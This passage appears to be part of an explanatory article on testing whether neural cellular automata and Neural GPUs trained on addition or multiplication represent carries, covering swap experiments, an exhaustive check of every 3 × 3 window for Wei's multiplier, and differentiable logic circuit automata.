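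The result depended on how the memory was divided. Swapping blocks of the 16 stored numbers matched the prediction in at most 79% of cases on average. Swapping along the directions in which the memory varies most raised this to 94%, and swapping along directions trained for the purpose raised it to 99%. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the 16 numbers. One likely reason for the difference is that the network also reads each sum digit from the same memory, so a crude swap moves the digit along with the carry, as in the hand-written automaton.

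These averages give equal weight to pairs of sums with different carries and pairs with the same carry. The same-carry pairs are included because a good swap should change nothing when the carries already agree. If a match means that all five output bits are right, a swap that did nothing would score 50%, because it would be right only when the carries agreed. With a larger share of same-carry pairs, a useless swap could score much higher.

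Chang and colleagues caution that a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested and doesn't prove that the network follows the formula exactly. Their network also has an easier task than a row of cells because it carries a value forward in its own memory instead of passing it to a neighbour. With four columns, no carry passes through more than three positions. But the experiment shows that researchers can find a carry in a gated network trained only on answers, even when no single stored number represents it.

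### Applying the tests to a Neural GPU

A standard Neural GPU holds 96 numbers at each position of the row, 24 in each of its four columns. Even for two 4-bit numbers, the run has 9 positions and 9 steps, so there are 7,776 values to search. Chang and colleagues narrowed their search by first finding the right moment in the run, then looking for directions within that state. The same approach should help here, but the search would also have to find the right cell, because the operands start end to end and their matching digits could meet in various places.

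Shared weights allow a stricter test. If a network passes a carry by the same local rule everywhere, the directions that hold the carry after three places should still hold it after thirty. Researchers could find these directions on sums with carry chains of up to five places, then use the same directions to swap carries much further along. Searching for new directions at each distance would make an accidental match more likely.

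Timing needs more care in a Neural GPU than in the adders of Zhechev and Walas. They trained their adders to give the right answer throughout the run, so the step at which an output settles is evidence of when the network computed it. A Neural GPU only has to give the right symbols at the last step, and its output column may hold something else until then. A better measure of timing is the step at which the carry reading changes at each position.

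A killing column placed in the middle of a chain gives a sharper test. Take two sums that differ only in whether the lowest column generates, with a column of two 0s halfway up. In an adder that passes only a carry, the difference between the runs should end at that column. If the network instead moves input digits upwards to combine them later, the difference will continue past it. In a Neural GPU, some digits have to move anyway to line up the two numbers, which complicates the comparison. It would be simpler in the adders of Zhechev and Walas, where the input stays in place, as long as both runs used the same random choices. (Each of their cells skips about half of its updates at random.)

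### Checking every window

All of these tests use samples. For an automaton with few possible values, researchers can prove that the rule is right by checking every window of neighboring values a cell could face, since the number of possible windows doesn't grow with the grid. Testing every input can't prove this, because each additional bit in the two numbers multiplies the number of pairs by four. There are 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers but about 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers, and even a perfect score on all of those wouldn't show that the rule works for 17-bit numbers.

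Wei's multiplier allows such a check. Its cells hold whole numbers, and the products collect in column 0. Under the correct rule, the cells in that column never exceed 3, because each new value is the sum of a remainder, a carry and an arriving product, each at most 1. The cells in the other columns hold only 0 or 1.

The network reads a 3 × 3 window, in which positions outside the grid count as −1. For grids at least two columns wide, the possible windows are:

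| Column of the middle cell | Away from the top and bottom edges | At the top or bottom edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 0 | 4³ × 2³ = 512 | 2 × 4² × 2² = 128 | 640 |
| A column with others on both sides | 4³ × 2⁶ = 4,096 | 2 × 4² × 2⁴ = 512 | 4,608 |
| The last column | 4³ × 2³ = 512 | 2 × 4² × 2² = 128 | 640 |

The powers of 4 are for the cells in column 0, and the powers of 2 are for the cells elsewhere. Windows that don't include column 0 contain only 0s and 1s, so the larger counts already include them. The total is 5,888 windows, and an ordinary computer could run the network on all of them in well under a second.

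If the network's output rounds to the right value every time, its next state is right on any grid, and so is every later state in the run. The automaton also can't stop until column 0 holds the finished product. While products are still moving, the outermost column that holds any of them empties at the next step. Once they have all arrived there, the lowest cell that holds a 2 or a 3 must change. A passing result would therefore prove the multiplier correct for numbers of every length, given enough time and memory.

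Researchers should also record how far each output is from the nearest rounding boundary. On a larger grid, a program may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result. That change could make an output of 1.4999 round to 2 instead of 1, but it would not affect how 1.02 rounds.

Wei reports tests on random pairs of numbers but no check of this kind. Those tests may have missed some rare windows. Other windows on the list may be impossible in a real multiplication, where an error on them would do no harm, so a failed check would not by itself show that the multiplier is wrong.

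In this automaton, a cell in column 0 sends a carry upwards exactly when it holds 2 or 3. This way of representing a carry was already in the states Wei used to train the network. A full check would therefore prove that the cells compute a carry, but it would not show that training on answers alone leads to one.

Nobody could write this kind of list for a Neural GPU, because its values are continuous and a single 3 × 3 window contains 216 of them. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2²¹⁶ possible windows, or about 10⁶⁵. A proof would have to cover ranges of values instead. For example, it might show that whenever a carry signal lies between 0.7 and 1, and the other values stay within stated limits, the signal at the next propagating column also lies between 0.7 and 1. That would prove that the carry moves on without fading.

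### Rules that come out as circuits

Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, train automata whose rule is a logic circuit from the start. Each cell holds a few bits, and fixed wires connect the gates that calculate its next state. Training chooses which of the 16 possible functions of two bits each gate computes. During training, every gate uses a weighted mixture of smooth versions of these functions. For instance, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which give the usual results for 0s and 1s but also accept values in between. This lets gradient descent adjust the weights. Afterwards each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the automaton runs entirely on 0s and 1s.

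They first trained one on the Game of Life, using all 512 possible 3 × 3 windows as the training set. It learned every case, so its rule is exact on a grid of any size. Wei's multiplier would need the same kind of complete check.

The next experiment by Miotti and colleagues is closer to learning addition from answers. They trained an automaton to turn a random 16 × 16 grid into a checkerboard in 20 steps, and the loss depended only on the final picture. The learned circuit had 22 active gates. After they removed the gates with no connection to the output, five were enough. The same circuit produced the pattern on a grid four times as long and wide, given four times as many steps.

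A circuit that can be printed in full can still be hard to understand. The Game of Life circuit uses 336 active gates for a rule that a person can state in a few sentences, and the circuit that grows a picture of a lizard uses 577. Researchers also can't always list every possible window. The checkerboard automaton has 8 bits per cell, so a 3 × 3 window has 2⁷² possible contents. However, software can often prove that two circuits are equivalent without trying every input.

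An adder could be much smaller, since calculating the sum digit and the outgoing carry from x(i), y(i) and the incoming carry takes five gates: two XORs, two ANDs and an OR. If training found that circuit, the carry would be the output of a particular gate, and anyone could read its formula and follow the wire to the next cell. Miotti and colleagues didn't try arithmetic, and they report that training needs extensive tuning and becomes numerically unstable on larger tasks, so it remains unknown whether their method would find those five gates from addition problems and their answers alone.
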